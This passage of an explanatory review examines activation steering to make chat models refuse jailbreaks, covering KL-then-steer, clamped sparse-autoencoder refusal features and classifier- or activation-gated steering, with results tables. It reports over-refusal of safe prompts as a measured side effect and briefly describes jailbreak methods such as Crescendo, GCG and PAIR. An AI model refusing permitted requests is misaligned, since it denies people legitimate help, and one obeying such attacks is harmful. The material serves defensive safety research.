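One batch in eight gets no vector, which keeps the new model close to the original when nobody is steering it. Training runs for about 13,000 steps, or 12 hours on one graphics processor. The developer then adds the harmlessness vector when running the model, as before.

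The quantity that training reduces is

L = average over v of KL(P_v ‖ P₀)

where P_v is the steered model's distribution over next tokens and P₀ is the original model's. For two distributions P and Q, KL(P ‖ Q) is the sum of P(z) · ln(P(z)/Q(z)) over all tokens z.

Suppose a user asks how to build a bike, and the original model would begin with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time. If steering shifts this to 60% and 40%, the penalty is

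0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31

If training brings the steered model back to 88% and 12%, the penalty drops to about 0.002. These invented figures illustrate how the method penalises any change in the probabilities, whether from needless refusal or garbled wording.

Stickland and colleagues built the training vectors from sentences about concepts, but the harmlessness vector comes from a different source. Any tolerance the model learns therefore has to carry over to a vector it wasn't trained on.

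### Why this need not cancel the safety effect

A model unaffected by any steering vector on any prompt would score perfectly on this objective, but steering it would be pointless. Stickland and colleagues acknowledge that training could in theory produce such a model, but report that it didn't in practice. They attribute this to the training text, which is almost entirely benign and looks nothing like jailbreak prompts, so the model learns to resist the vector only on ordinary requests.

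In the earlier logit example, adding 4 to the refusal logit on every prompt made the model refuse 88% of harmful requests and 12% of benign ones. If retraining cut the effective push on benign prompts from 4 to 1 and left the push on harmful prompts at 4, the model would refuse 0.7% of benign requests and still refuse 88% of harmful ones. The retrained weights would then make the strength of the steering depend on the prompt, without a hand-written rule.

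The weakness of such a gate is that it would respond to whether a prompt resembles UltraChat rather than whether it is harmful. A plainly worded harmful request might look ordinary enough to lose some protection, while an odd but innocent prompt might still cause the full side effects. The published attack rates mix plain and disguised requests, so they can't show how often either happens.

### How much capability the retraining recovered

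| Strength | Model | Manual jailbreaks succeeding | Prefill attacks succeeding | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| 0 | Retrained | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| −0.5 | Original | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| −0.5 | Retrained | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| −0.75 | Original | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| −0.75 | Retrained | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

At −0.75 the two models are equally safe on both tests, and the retrained one scores half a point higher on MT-Bench. This is good evidence that retraining didn't cancel the safety effect. But steering had lowered the original model's score by 1.86 points, and retraining recovered only about a quarter of that, much less than the paper's title, *Steering Without Side Effects*, suggests.

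The retrained model looks better at −0.5, where it stops about as many manual jailbreaks as the original does at −0.75 and scores only 0.1 lower on MT-Bench than the unsteered original. But this setting barely helps against the prefill attack, which still succeeds in 44 of 50 attempts, compared with 46 against the unsteered original.

Some of the retrained model's advantage on MT-Bench may be luck. Stickland and colleagues trained four versions, which scored 6.44, 6.44, 6.49 and 6.63 without steering. They kept the best and reported its results on the same benchmark. The other three scored slightly below the original model.

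Retraining under steering could have changed the model's safety even with the vector off, but the attack rates at strength 0 suggest it didn't. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied nearly the reverse procedure, which adds a vector for a bad trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Earlier work had recommended that procedure because it preserved MMLU accuracy, but Tang and colleagues found that it did change refusal behaviour, by an amount that depended on the trait.

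Researchers can also change the steering edit instead of the model. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the new activation that reaches the desired alignment with the target direction while disturbing other directions as little as possible. It uses statistics of the model's normal activations to penalize shifts in some directions more than in others. This avoids the 12 hours of training and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches directly, and KL-then-steer is not among the 23 methods that Yang and colleagues tested.

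### The 44% figure

The best method adds the rank-128 DPO weights to the retrained model and steers it at −0.125. Manual jailbreaks succeed against it 13.5% of the time, compared with 20.3% for the original model, a reduction of about a third. The paper's abstract says that this method prevents 44% of jailbreak attacks while leaving helpfulness almost unchanged, but the results don't support the 44% figure.

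The introduction gives the accompanying loss on MT-Bench as 1.5%. That matches a score of 6.43, which both the retrained model steered at −0.5 and DPO alone received. The combined model scored 6.30, a loss of 3.5%. The abstract of the later NeurIPS workshop version repeats the 44%, so Stickland and colleagues evidently didn't consider it a mistake. A third is the better figure because it follows from the published rates.

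Most of that third comes from DPO, which on its own brings manual jailbreaks down to 14.3%. Retraining and steering together remove another 0.8 points. The prefill attack's success rate falls from 78% to 76%, a difference of one request out of 50. Stickland and colleagues are more careful in their discussion than in the abstract. They conclude that steering is useful on top of fine-tuning but can't replace it, and that none of their techniques brings jailbreaks close to zero.

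### The same model steered against sycophancy

Twelve hours of retraining is easier to justify if the retrained model works with many vectors. Stickland and colleagues tested this by steering the same retrained model away from sycophancy. They used a version of TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, in which the user suggests a randomly chosen answer. They computed the vector from 40 held-out examples.

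| Model and strength | Chose the user's answer | Correct | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0 | 71% | 28% | 6.53 |
| Original, −1 | 41% | 37% | 6.45 |
| Original, −1.5 | 28% | 33% | 6.13 |
| Retrained, 0 | 68% | 28% | 6.63 |
| Retrained, −1 | 35% | 41% | 6.61 |
| Retrained, −1.5 | 22% | 39% | 6.24 |

Steering works much better here than it did against jailbreaks. At a strength of −1, the original model sides with the user far less often and answers more questions correctly, while its MT-Bench score falls by only 0.08. The retrained model does better on every measure at the same strength. When the user makes no suggestion, the retrained model's accuracy at −1 is 44%, compared with 37% for the original.

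Accuracy falls again at −1.5, although sycophancy keeps falling. A model that ignored random suggestions would still agree with some of them by chance. Strong steering may therefore make the model avoid the user's answer, which is no more reliable than following it. This was clearest when the original model was steered at −1.5 and also prompted to use its own judgement. It chose the user's answer only 9% of the time and answered 23% of questions correctly.

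### Steering only the prompts a classifier flags

Stickland and colleagues also tried an explicit gate, which applies steering only if a classifier labels the prompt unsafe. One classifier was a logistic probe, which converts a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer 20 activation into a probability and adds almost no computation. Its 7,500 training prompts included harmless requests in jailbreak formats, to keep it from treating every such format as harmful. The other was Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model from Meta that roughly doubles the number of parameters a developer has to run.

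The probe flagged 20% of the MT-Bench questions, which are all benign, and 67% of the prompts in the manual jailbreak test. Llama Guard 2 flagged none of the MT-Bench questions and 70% of the jailbreak prompts. Some of the jailbreak prompts they didn't flag were ambiguous, such as requests for fiction about a crime, so not flagging them wasn't always a mistake. The probe's false-positive rate may be slightly higher on other benign prompts, because its layer was chosen by how well it recognised MT-Bench questions as safe.

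All the steered results below are at −0.5.

| Model | Gate | Manual jailbreaks succeeding | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 19.3% | 6.05 |
| Original | Probe | 19.6% | 6.43 |
| Original | Llama Guard 2 | 20.0% | 6.53 |
| Retrained | None | 17.7% | 6.43 |
| Retrained | Probe | 19.6% | 6.59 |
| Retrained | Llama Guard 2 | 19.2% | 6.63 |

Both gates protected MT-Bench well. With Llama Guard 2 the scores equal the unsteered ones exactly, because the gate never opened on those questions.

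Steering only the prompts that a classifier flagged kept less than half of the safety benefit. Steering every prompt had cut successful jailbreaks on the retrained model by 2.7 points. The cut was 0.8 points when the probe selected the prompts and 1.2 when Llama Guard 2 did, although both flagged about two thirds of the attack prompts. These differences are small enough to be noise. If they are real, a likely reason is that steering can only help on attacks that would otherwise succeed, and a prompt disguised well enough to get past the model's own training is also more likely to get past a classifier.

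Stickland and colleagues describe the original model gated by Llama Guard 2 as comparable to the retrained model with no gate. Their MT-Bench scores are close, at 6.53 and 6.43. On jailbreaks, however, the gated original model is at 20.0%, almost the same as the 20.3% without steering. Stickland and colleagues give no gated results for the prefill attack, where the requests are openly harmful and a classifier might have caught more of them.

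## Phi-3 Mini: a refusal feature held on for every prompt or only for unsafe ones

On Llama 2 Chat, steering made the model only slightly safer, and the gates kept less than half of that gain. In November 2024, O'Brien and colleagues tried a much stronger edit on Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter chat model that Microsoft had already trained extensively for safety. They held a single sparse autoencoder feature at a high value. The model then refused nearly all unsafe prompts in one test, but it also refused most of the safe ones and lost more than half of its accuracy on school maths. A gated version avoided most of this damage. The experiment raised the question of why a feature linked to refusal should affect maths at all, which researchers were still working on in 2026.

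### Encode, clamp, decode

The SAE reads activations after layer 6. It has 24,576 features, eight for every number in an activation, and allows only 32 of them to be non-zero on any one token. Training it on about 2 billion tokens, mostly web text, took roughly a week on one graphics processor. Steering an activation h then takes four steps:

1. Encode the activation as a list of feature values, z = E(h).
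2. Clamp feature i by replacing its value zᵢ with a chosen number c.
3. Decode the edited list back into an activation.
4. Add the error h − D(z), which is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and pass the sum to the next layer.

The decoder D multiplies each feature's value by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Every feature except the clamped one therefore cancels out:

h′ = D(z with zᵢ = c) + h − D(z) = h + (c − zᵢ)wᵢ

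Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i. This is the basic steering equation with a strength of c − zᵢ, which varies from token to token. The training settings fix the length of every direction at 1, so clamping an inactive feature to 12 adds a vector of length 12.

If a developer skips the fourth step, the model also loses whatever the SAE can't represent. O'Brien and colleagues report that using the SAE without any clamping lowered MMLU from 68.80% to 66.46% and raised GSM8K from 82.50% to 85.67%. An unclamped SAE would change nothing if the error were added back, so they presumably left the error out of that run. These two scores will later help in working out how often the gate opened.

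### Finding feature 22373

To find a refusal feature, O'Brien and colleagues asked Phi-3 Mini to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail and identified 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped these features to 12, one at a time, and ran the model on 250 random prompts from WildGuard.

| Clamped feature | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
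|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 5.8% |
| 22373 | 97% | 65% |
| 20528 | 84% | 18% |

The main experiments used feature 22373 because it raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most. But it also narrowed the gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe prompts from 52 points to 32, so the model became worse at telling the two apart. Feature 20528 widened the gap to 66 points. On the full tests, also at a clamp of 12, the model with feature 20528 refused 79.10% of unsafe and 19.47% of safe WildGuard prompts and scored 76.88% on GSM8K. The main results therefore come from a feature that raises refusals unusually strongly, and a developer could have had a better trade-off by choosing another feature from the same search.

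### Clamping the feature on every prompt

O'Brien and colleagues compared two clamp values against a system prompt instructing the model to be responsible and refuse repeated attempts to bypass its safety instructions. They also tried attention steering, which makes selected parts of the model attend more strongly to that prompt.

| Setting | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K | Crescendo attacks succeeding |
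|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.33% | 6.03% | 68.80% | 82.50% | 55.92% |
| Clamp 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 58.62% | 69.98% | 42.74% |
| Clamp 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 35.98% | 35.56% | 32.58% |
| System prompt | 69.50% | 18.10% | 68.00% | 83.50% | 29.36% |
| Attention steering | 91.60% | 56.40% | 56.30% | 69.10% | 67.70% |

Raising the clamp value from 10 to 12 increased refusals of unsafe prompts by only 5 percentage points, but it increased refusals of safe prompts by 28 points and halved the GSM8K score. At 12, MMLU accuracy was 11 points above guessing, compared with 44 points above guessing without steering. On XSTest, the unsteered model already refused 90.5% of unsafe prompts, so steering could add little safety. A clamp of 12 raised that refusal rate to 94.0% and raised refusals of safe prompts from 21.6% to 45.6%.

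Crescendo is a multi-turn attack. GPT-4o plays the attacker and talks to the model for up to ten turns, starting with innocent questions, such as the history of the Molotov cocktail, and working towards a harmful request. The averages cover five topics with about 100 conversations each. The system prompt appears to do slightly better than a clamp of 12, with almost no drop in MMLU or GSM8K scores.

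That comparison is unreliable, however. O'Brien and colleagues also report a run with the system prompt alone, as a baseline for attention steering, in which Crescendo succeeded 71.2% of the time rather than 29.36%. They attribute the discrepancy to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge. The 42-point gap between the two runs with the same prompt is larger than any effect of steering on Crescendo in the table. Some of the protection at a clamp of 12 may also come from the model becoming less competent.

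### Lower clamps and a second feature

Clamping features 22373 and 20528 together at low values improved safety with the smallest loss of capability. The test used GCG, an attack that adds a computer-generated string of tokens to a harmful request to make the model begin its answer with "Sure". "Direct" strings came from a search on Phi-3 Mini itself, and "transferred" strings came from a search on other models.

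| Clamp on both features | Direct attacks succeeding | Transferred attacks succeeding | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.75% | 25.90% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| 4 | 13.00% | 6.90% | 65.79% | 84.46% |
| 5 | 8.00% | 4.05% | 64.22% | 83.70% |
| 6 | 3.25% | 1.50% | 61.67% | 81.65% |

A clamp of 4 stops three quarters of the direct attacks and lowers the MMLU score by 3 points. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the attack strings work by suppressing refusal features. If so, a small increase is enough to restore them. But the search for direct attack strings used the unsteered model, and an attacker who could search against the steered model might do better. The published results also don't report refusals of safe prompts at these clamps.

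Low clamps did little against PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language. PAIR succeeded 91.44% of the time without steering. Clamping feature 22373 alone lowered that to 86.88% at a clamp of 4, 41.10% at 10 and 10.01% at 12. The clamps that protected against PAIR also badly damaged the model, and adding the second feature at high values made the damage worse. With both features at 12, the model refused 90.26% of safe WildGuard prompts and scored 25.97% on MMLU, about what guessing would give.

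### Llama 3.1 and Qwen3

The same search on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) found feature 28305. Clamp values don't carry over between models, and the useful range for Llama 3.1 was much lower.

| Clamp | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.81% | 3.07% | 67.95% | 78.85% |
| 1.5 | 72.81% | 6.88% | 65.56% | 81.43% |
| 2.5 | 79.97% | 11.85% | 59.09% | 60.65% |
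| 3 | 82.23% | 16.19% | 53.13% | 7.05% |
| 4 | 84.48% | 24.97% | 40.04% | 0.38% |

With the feature clamped at 1.5, the model's refusal rate rises by 13 points on unsafe prompts and 4 points on safe ones, and its MMLU score falls by 2 points. That is a reasonable trade, and better than the one in the paper's main table, which shows only a clamp of 2.5. The main table also lists the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts as 60.65%, while the appendix lists 8.00% for the same setting. The 60.65% is probably a copying error, since it is also the GSM8K score.

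Between 2.5 and 3, GSM8K accuracy falls from 60.65% to 7.05%, while MMLU accuracy falls by only 6 points. Raj's vectors also did more harm to maths that the model had to write out than to multiple-choice answers.

Over-refusal has also appeared in newer models. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the search on two Qwen3 models, starting from a refusal to help with hacking. In the 4-billion-parameter model, steering raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 40.5% to 54.9% and of safe ones from 4.4% to 30.7%, so the refusal rate rose more on safe prompts than on unsafe ones. Steering with a random feature cut refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from 68.5% to 2.3%. But the researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so nonsense would count as compliance, and they ran no capability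 benchmarks.

### Why unrelated abilities fell

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered Phi-3 Mini's benchmark answers, so refusals do not seem to explain its lower scores. Accuracy fell in all 57 MMLU subjects, including harmless ones such as marketing, where it went from 89% to 41%. It fell least in college mathematics, from 35% to 30%, but it had little room to fall there because the unsteered model scored only 10 points above guessing.

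The steered model also chose option C far more often than any other letter. This suggests that some of the lost marks reflect a habit in answering rather than missing knowledge. A model that always answers C scores about 25%. If this habit were the only fault, the model would have to fall back on C in about three quarters of questions to score 35.98%:

0.25 × 68.8% + 0.75 × 25% ≈ 36%

GSM8K has no answer letters, though, and the score there fell even further. Something beyond the choice of letter must have gone wrong.

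To test whether the damage was specific to refusal, O'Brien and colleagues clamped feature 216, which makes the model talk about Western philosophy. This lowered benchmark scores as much as clamping the refusal feature did, and sometimes more. The model brought up Kant when asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, and it named Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Forcing a feature from this SAE to a high value therefore seems to be harmful in itself, and the damage is unlikely to come from a conflict between safety and capability.

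Another of their experiments suggests that feature 22373 is involved in more than refusal. They multiplied the feature's existing value instead of clamping it, so prompts where the feature is inactive should be unaffected. Multiplying by 100 barely changed MMLU. It raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 21.6% to 32.8% and had no effect on refusals of unsafe ones. Multiplying by 500 cut MMLU to 1.80%, far below chance, so the model had mostly stopped giving usable answers. The feature must have been weakly active on ordinary exam questions, where there was nothing to refuse. Its own activity therefore can't be used to decide which prompts to steer, at least in this SAE.

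The size of the edit is another possible cause. According to Xu and colleagues, later layers handle an activation less reliably the further it lies from normal ones. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely matches none that a real prompt could produce. But this result also holds for weak steering, which often does little harm, so leaving the set of natural activations can't by itself explain the damage.

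The direction of a steering edit matters as well as its size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three features related to introspective topics, such as the philosophy of mind, and compared the result with random edits that changed the length and angle of activations by the same amount. They used six test prompts, half of them on everyday matters such as soup recipes. In Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters), answers broke down into placeholder text in 7 of 72 cases when the three features were suppressed together, against 6 of 2,400 for the random edits. They found the same contrast in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. This supports the general point but doesn't explain feature 22373 in particular, because O'Brien's team amplified a single feature rather than suppressing several.

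The random edits also did harm, reducing the variety of the model's vocabulary by a third. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that the usual checks for broken text, which look for loops and odd lengths, detected no problem at settings where vocabulary had shrunk to a third of its normal variety. This makes it harder to accept O'Brien and colleagues' claim, made without any measurement, that their steered model stayed coherent overall.

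### Forecasting side effects before steering

If the choice of feature matters this much, it would help to know which ones are safe to steer without testing them all. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict this for 300 features in each of four models, the largest being Llama 3.1. He uses two measures:

- Stability is how consistently a feature changes the model's logits from one context to another. It is the average alignment between each context's change and the mean change, ignoring sign.
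- Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the logits.

A first-order approximation shows why prediction might work. Adding αw to an activation changes a later feature j by about

Δuⱼ ≈ α · (gⱼ · w)

where gⱼ records how sensitive feature j is to each number in the activation. A direction that overlaps with many of these sensitivities will disturb many features. Some of that overlap should be visible in the SAE's weights or in records of which features are active together.

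The forecasts worked moderately well, with rank correlations between predicted and measured collateral counts ranging from 0.38 in Gemma 2 to 0.63 in Llama 3.1. Duan then ranked unseen features by their forecasts and tested steering with the best and worst of them on new text. In Llama 3.1, the features with the best forecasts had 26% less collateral spread than those with the worst, but were no more stable. In GPT-2, they did better on both measures. The most useful predictor differed between models, so a developer would have to refit the forecast for each one. Duan measured changes in SAE features on Wikipedia text, so it is unclear whether his method would have flagged feature 22373 as likely to harm maths performance.

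Crowding, meaning how many other features point in nearly the same direction, may predict how strongly a feature must be steered to raise refusals. If two directions have an alignment of 0.4, pushing 12 units along one also pushes 4.8 units along the other. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest strength at which a feature raised refusals by 10 points. Crowded features generally needed less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 but only about −0.2 in Llama 3.1. The easiest features to steer had neighbours that also pointed towards refusal.

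Features that are easier to steer may have more side effects, because pushing one also moves its neighbours. In GPT-2, Duan found more collateral spread among crowded features. Feature 22373 produced more refusals than feature 20528 at the same clamp and did more damage, which would fit this pattern, but no one has published figures for how crowded either feature is. Khan and colleagues didn't test for unrelated harm, which they call the most important open question.

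SAEs also often split one concept into several similar features, so a developer who steers with only one may have to push it unusually hard. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, add similar features that the usual rankings miss. With one common ranking method, this raised the success rate for making Llama 2 less toxic from 80.8% to 85.3% with no loss of fluency, but in Gemma 2 the gain was only 0.02 points. They didn't test refusal or benchmarks such as MMLU.

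### A classifier as the gate

O'Brien and colleagues also tried conditional steering, an idea they took from Lee and colleagues. They clamped feature 22373 to 12 only when a classifier labeled the prompt unsafe. The classifier, released with WildGuard, has 7 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as Phi-3 Mini.

If the gate opens on a fraction f of the test items, and those items are typical of the test, the score should be

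score = (1 − f) × unsteered + f × steered

Rearranging gives an estimate of how often the gate opened:

f = (unsteered − score) / (unsteered − steered)

| Measure | No steering | Always steered | Gated | Implied f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.33% | 96.02% | 85.90% | 73% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.03% | 68.36% | 9.10% | 5% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.60% | 45.60% | 22.00% | 2% |
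| MMLU | 68.80% | 35.98% | 66.19% | 8% |
| GSM8K | 82.50% | 35.56% | 84.69% | −5% |

The gate kept 73% of the safety gain on WildGuard and avoided nearly all of the over-refusal, a much better result than on Llama 2 Chat. But the classifier's training data was the same kind as the test data, so it may catch fewer unsafe prompts elsewhere.

The assumption that steered prompts are typical is doubtful. The classifier probably flags the most obviously unsafe prompts, many of which Phi-3 Mini would have refused without steering. Steering adds few refusals on those, so the classifier may well have turned it on for more than 73% of unsafe prompts. The safe prompts it wrongly flags are likely to resemble harmful ones, so the steered model may refuse them more often than the average of 68%.

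The negative figure for GSM8K is impossible, because f is the share of questions on which the gate opens. It could be noise, but the gated scores are close to those of the unclamped SAE (66.46% on MMLU and 85.67% on GSM8K), so the SAE may be affecting scores even when the gate is closed. Using the unclamped scores as the unsteered scores gives an f of about 1% on MMLU and 2% on GSM8K, which is more plausible for exam questions. However, O'Brien and colleagues say that prompts labelled safe bypass the SAE completely. The 8% estimate for MMLU is best treated as an upper bound, because some of the loss may come from the SAE rather than from false alarms.

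A developer with a good classifier could skip steering and block every flagged prompt. With the same estimates of f, blocking would refuse about 89% of unsafe WildGuard prompts and 11% of safe ones, compared with 86% and 9% for steering. At a clamp of 12, steering is nearly the same as blocking. Its one advantage is that about a third of the safe prompts flagged by mistake still get an answer, though from a model that steering has made much worse overall. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only borderline prompts, where the classifier is unsure. That seems a better use of steering, but they didn't test it.

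False alarms would also do less harm if the edit itself were less damaging. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) strengthen refusal features only for the first few tokens of the answer. Throughout the answer, they also switch off features that support the harmful reply the model began in a trial run. They report that this largely preserved general ability in two small Qwen3.5 models, and that a gate on the prompt minimized the remaining side effects. In their tests, some earlier SAE methods looked safe only because the output had collapsed. Their test prompts hide harmful requests inside plausible tasks, and they revised the prompts until Qwen3.5 answered most of them harmfully, so the unsteered model was bound to do badly.

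O'Brien and colleagues tested the Phi-3 gate only on single prompts. Steering every prompt cut the success rate of Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, from 55.92% to 32.58%, but they report no multi-turn result for the gated version. Crescendo builds up through messages that each look innocent, so a classifier that reads only the latest message might turn steering on too late or not at all. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that the gate probably inherits the classifier's weakness to jailbreaks.

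## Conditional activation steering: a gate that reads the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues used a large external classifier to decide when to steer. Two months earlier, in September 2024, Lee and colleagues had shown that this decision can be based on the model's own activations, with almost no extra computation. Their method, conditional activation steering (CAST), made seven open models refuse most harmful prompts and very few harmless ones. But Lee and colleagues measured little besides refusals, and later tests by other groups found that CAST often steers on harmless prompts unlike those used to set it up.

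### A behaviour vector and a condition vector

CAST adds one factor to the basic steering equation:

h′ = h + f(s) · αv

Here v is the behaviour vector, in this case a refusal vector, and s is a score for the prompt. The function f is 1 if s falls on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise.

To build the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues took 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of requests to chat models. They attached 100 refusing and 100 compliant openings to each, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs, and averaged the activations over the attached words. They built the condition vector c from contrasting prompts instead of contrasting answers. A language model wrote 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories. The researchers paired each prompt with a random Alpaca instruction and averaged the activations over every token of the prompt.

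Both vectors come from principal component analysis instead of a difference in means. The method subtracts the overall mean from the activations and finds the direction along which they vary most. If the largest source of variation is whether a prompt is harmful, that direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. If prompt length causes more variation, the direction may partly track length, a bias that Lee and colleagues warn about.

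The score s is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c, which is the part of h that lies along c:

s = cos(h, proj_c h) = |h · c| / (|h| |c|)

The projection always points to the same side as h, so s can't be negative. The score measures how strongly an activation lies along the condition's axis, but not in which direction. The published version also applies a tanh function to the numbers in the projection, which doesn't change this. Harmful prompts can score higher or lower than harmless ones, depending on where a model's ordinary activations lie.

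A grid search chooses the layer, threshold and direction of comparison for each model. It tries combinations on the training prompts, using only the first half of the layers, and keeps the one with the highest F1 score. This score is high only if the gate opens on most harmful prompts and few harmless ones. In Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, the gate opens when s at layer 7 is below 0.048. In Zephyr, it opens when s at layer 2 is above 0.558. The researchers chose the steering strength and the steered layers by hand.

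### Two prompts through the gate

Suppose c = (1, 2, 2), which has length 3, and the search has set the gate to open above 0.5. The two activations below are invented, and each has length 7.

| Prompt | h | h · c | s | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I forge a prescription? | (6, 2, 3) | 16 | 16/21 = 0.76 | Open |
| How do I read a prescription? | (2, 3, −6) | −4 | 4/21 = 0.19 | Closed |

At later layers, the model adds αv to the activations of the first prompt and leaves those of the second unchanged. An activation of (−6, −2, −3), the negative of the forger's, would also score 0.76 and open the gate.

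### The test on 950 prompts

Lee and colleagues tested the gate on 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. Each cell gives the refusal rates without steering, with steering on every prompt, and with the gate.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% / 98.0% / 83.3% | 1.0% / 91.8% / 2.4% |
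| Qwen 1.5 (1.8B) | 45.8% / 100% / 90.7% | 0.0% / 96.4% / 2.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 (32B) | 80.7% / 84.4% / 86.7% | 3.0% / 80.6% / 3.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% / 93.3% / 86.2% | 5.2% / 89.6% / 6.0% |

Without a gate, the vector is almost useless, because the steered models refuse nearly everything. With the gate, six of the seven models kept between 76% and 83% of the safety gain. The exception was the larger Qwen, for which steering every prompt had added less than 4 points. For comparison, Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta had trained for safety, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. CAST raised several models with weaker safety training above 76.2% on harmful prompts, and most experiments took less than an hour of work.

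The test was easy for the gate. The harmful training prompts were machine-written variations on SORRY-Bench prompts, and all the harmless prompts, in both training and testing, came from Alpaca. A gate that had only learned to tell the two collections apart would score just as well.

Lee and colleagues also counted refusals loosely. Besides using a trained classifier, they counted any response as a refusal if it contained one of a list of words and phrases, including "illegal", "violence" and "consequences". A response that gave the requested plan for a robbery and mentioned violence would count as a refusal. This affects the unsteered models too, so the increases in refusal rates under steering are more reliable than the rates themselves.

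### Combining conditions

A developer can build several condition vectors and join them with "or". Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite Alpaca prompts to fit five categories: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. They then set rules such as "refuse if the prompt is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion". Each condition has its own layer and threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, the check for legal questions runs at layer 4 and the check for hate speech at layer 7, and either can switch on the same refusal vector.

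Rules can also remove refusals by subtracting the vector when a condition holds. Adding refusals in some categories while removing them in others worked less well, because the rules can conflict. False alarms are another likely problem with long rules. If five independent conditions each hold for 2% of harmless prompts, a rule that joins them with "or" holds for almost 10%.

Reversing the comparison makes the gate open on exactly the prompts that previously left it closed. A health assistant can then refuse everything that fails the health condition, without the developer having to list forbidden topics. The restriction also held for four categories absent from the training data, including gambling and malware. It worked better the more the permitted category differed from the others, so restricting a model to hate speech was more effective than restricting it to legal opinions, although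 developers are much more likely to want a legal assistant.

### Does the gate preserve usefulness?

The original paper's only evidence for this is the refusal rate on ordinary Alpaca instructions. Lee and colleagues didn't test knowledge, maths or conversation, and they didn't use XSTest or a similar dataset.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 50 requests per model that the model had answered harmfully. For each request, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants and 10 benign neighbours. Five of the neighbours kept the request's structure but had a harmless aim, and the other five reused its harmful words in a harmless question. The gated and ungated versions used the same refusal vector at the same strength, so comparing them isolates the gate's effect.

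| Model | Steering | Harmful requests refused | Benign neighbours answered | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | None | 31.2% | 97.1% | |
| | Every prompt | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 |
| | CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | None | 18.2% | 98.8% | |
| | Every prompt | 87.1% | 28.4% | −17.20 |
| | CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | −0.52 |
| Mistral (7B) | None | 32.2% | 99.2% | |
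| | Every prompt | 89.9% | 63.2% | −21.62 |
| | CAST | 67.5% | 91.4% | −1.16 |

CAST almost eliminates the loss on MMLU in these three models. But it raises Llama 3.1's refusal rate on the benign neighbours from 3% to 29%. The formula used for the Phi-3 gate gives an estimated opening rate of about 88% on the harmful requests here and 53% on the benign neighbours. For the original test on Hermes 2 Pro, it gives 81% on harmful requests and 1.5% on random instructions. The gate evidently separates harmful requests from random instructions much better than from harmless requests on the same subject.

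Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because Canesse and colleagues chose the threshold on held-out prompts that included benign neighbours. Under CAST, Llama 3.1 answered 70.8% of the neighbours written by Mistral Large and even fewer, 60.6%, of those written by GPT-4o.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that CAST is highly sensitive to its settings. Useful thresholds lay between 0 and 0.1 in Hermes 2 Pro and between 0.4 and 0.6 in Zephyr, so every model needs its own search. A threshold that suits one set of prompts may also fail on another. For example, *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that the gate classifies most maths questions as harmful. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) used a CAST gate with other vectors, including one meant to reduce social bias. The gate opened too often on the bias questions, which resembled the Alpaca prompts used to calibrate it. For most behaviours,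 the gate reduced side effects compared with ungated steering that was otherwise equally unrestricted, but it did not remove them.

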